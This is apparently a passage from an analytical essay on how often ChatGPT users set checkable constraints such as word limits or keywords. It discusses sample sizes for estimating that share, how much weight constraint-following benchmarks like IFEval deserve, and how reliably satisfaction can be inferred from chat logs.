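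About 2,170 requests would be enough to measure a 6% share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.01²). This assumes that the requests come from separate conversations and that the labels are right. Labeling each request twice, at one minute per label, would take about 72 hours.

OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* gives a monthly sample size of 100,000 messages. A sample that large would reduce the sampling error for a 6% share to about 0.15 points, but only a model could label so many messages every month. A one-point error in the model's specificity would shift the corrected share by more than a point. Checking a specificity of 0.95 to within one point requires hand-labelling about 1,800 requests that have no constraints, so using a model saves little reading for a single estimate. It becomes worthwhile when a company wants to track the share from month to month.

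A sample of 2,170 would be too small to give a rate for every kind of task. It would include only about 100 Technical Help messages, and if 30% of them had a constraint, the margin of error would be nine percentage points either way. The researchers could instead take 500 messages from each topic and use the formula to weight each topic's rate by its share of traffic.

Privacy is the harder problem because OpenAI's researchers promised not to read users' messages. Hand labels would have to come from people who agree to share their chats, and they may not be typical users. As a compromise, the researchers could measure the classifier's errors on volunteers' chats and then run it on private ones. This assumes that its errors are similar in both, which they could partly test by comparing error rates among volunteers who use ChatGPT in very different ways.

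### How much weight rare constraints deserve

Developers could use the share to decide how much a test such as IFEval should count when they compare models. Suppose model A is 10 points better than model B on requests with checkable constraints, and B is 1 point better on everything else. If each kind of request counts in proportion to its frequency, A is better overall only when the share is above about 9%, and the three estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

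| Share with checkable constraints | Value of A's lead | Value of B's lead | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.60 | 0.94 | B |
| 15% | 1.50 | 0.85 | A |
| 36% | 3.60 | 0.64 | A |

The models tie if about 9% of requests are constraint-heavy, which is well within the range of the direct counts. So for a choice this close, current data aren't enough to determine which model serves users better.

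Checkable constraints arguably deserve little weight because few requests contain them. If 94% of requests have none, a developer that spends most of its effort on word counts and required keywords neglects nearly everything people ask for. Training on checkable constraints has also made some models worse at general requests. And if most constraints concern content or tone, even users who set constraints get limited benefit from a model that excels at counting words.

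One reply is that frequency doesn't account for how serious a failure is. Weighting requests by both would favour model A, even if only 6% of requests were constrained, once a failure on a constrained request was about 1.6 times as serious as another failure. It could easily be that serious for someone whose application form rejects any answer over 200 words.

But the harm a failure causes can also be a reason to give checkable constraints less weight. A user can usually see that a table is missing or a paragraph is too long, and can fix it with a follow-up such as "shorter". A wrong answer about a medicine may look correct and do far more damage. Potential harm justifies giving checkable constraints more weight only where a violation is damaging or hard to notice, as when a program silently drops a record with a badly formatted date.

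Constraints can also damage the rest of the answer, so constrained requests are harder than they appear in a test of the constraint alone. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took maths, question-answering and coding tasks that a model had already solved. They then added five constraints that described features of its successful answer, such as its length, keywords and method. The model had met all five without being asked, yet often failed the task the second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models, still solved 91.4% of the tasks on average. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but still solved only 50.8% of the coding tasks.

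Some of this loss has nothing to do with constraints, because a model that solved a task by luck may fail on the next attempt. Qi and colleagues also reworded the maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions. Six models lost an average of 5.4% of their correct answers after the rewording, compared with 10.6% when the constraints were added, so constraints account for about half of the loss in maths. A test can detect this remaining effect only if it sets a constraint, such as a word limit, and also checks the answer to the maths problem.

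The other main reply is that people also use these models outside chat. A weight of 6% would make no sense for a coding agent or a company that wants to process invoices. *AGENTIF* also has a category for constraints on tools, such as using the right type of value or staying off the internet. Software can enforce a JSON schema more easily than rules about when to use a tool. Those rules may deserve more weight than a test of output formats alone would give them.

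A separate weight for each use is therefore better than a single number, especially since OpenAI's figures show how much requests at work differ from personal ones. A company choosing a writing assistant for its staff could label a few hundred of their requests and get a more useful weight than any global average.

Checkable constraints are also worth keeping in tests even if they are rare, because a program gives the same result every time, whereas people disagree about judged constraints. When two groups of paid labellers decided whether answers met 982 constraints from RealInstruct, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.44. Ferraz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precise tests of unrealistic requests and noisier tests of realistic ones. A small, precise test can show that a new version of a model has become worse at counting words, but it shouldn't make up half of the overall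 score just because it is easy to run.

### Whether users are happier with advice

OpenAI has some evidence on how well ChatGPT serves different kinds of request. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 read the user's next message, where there was one, and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio of good to bad exchanges was substantially higher for Asking messages than for Doing messages. Among topics, it was above 7 for Self-Expression, compared with 2.7 for Technical Help and 1.7 for Multimedia.

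This could mean that models do worse when people want a specific output, which would be a reason to give constrained tasks more weight than their frequency suggests. But Doing requests aren't the same as constrained requests, and the topics with the lowest ratios include image requests. Users may also spot faults more easily in an output, such as a birthday card with a bad joke, than in an answer about a tax rule, and they may thank ChatGPT for an answer that is wrong. A classifier could also read "now make it shorter" as a complaint even if the user was happy with the draft.

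The classifier is also unreliable. On 149 public messages, it agreed with the most common human label with a kappa of 0.14 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.27). Pairs of human labelers agreed only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.20. The labelers saw the user's messages but not ChatGPT's answer, which made the task harder. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is hard to infer from text alone.

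They also compared the labels with about 60,000 cases in which a user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labelled good as bad. After a thumbs down, the two labels were about equally likely, so the classifier missed much of the dissatisfaction. If "unknown" was equally common after both kinds of click, slightly more than half of the "bad" labels followed a thumbs up, because 86% of the clicks were thumbs up.

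Random errors of this sort would usually make the gap between Asking and Doing look smaller than it is, so the gap could still be real. Chatterji and colleagues also report that direct feedback from users is more positive for Asking. Errors that affect one group more than the other, such as counting requests for revisions as complaints, are a greater concern. To find out whether constraints contribute to the gap, OpenAI could compare thumbs-up rates for Doing messages on the same topic, with and without a stated constraint.
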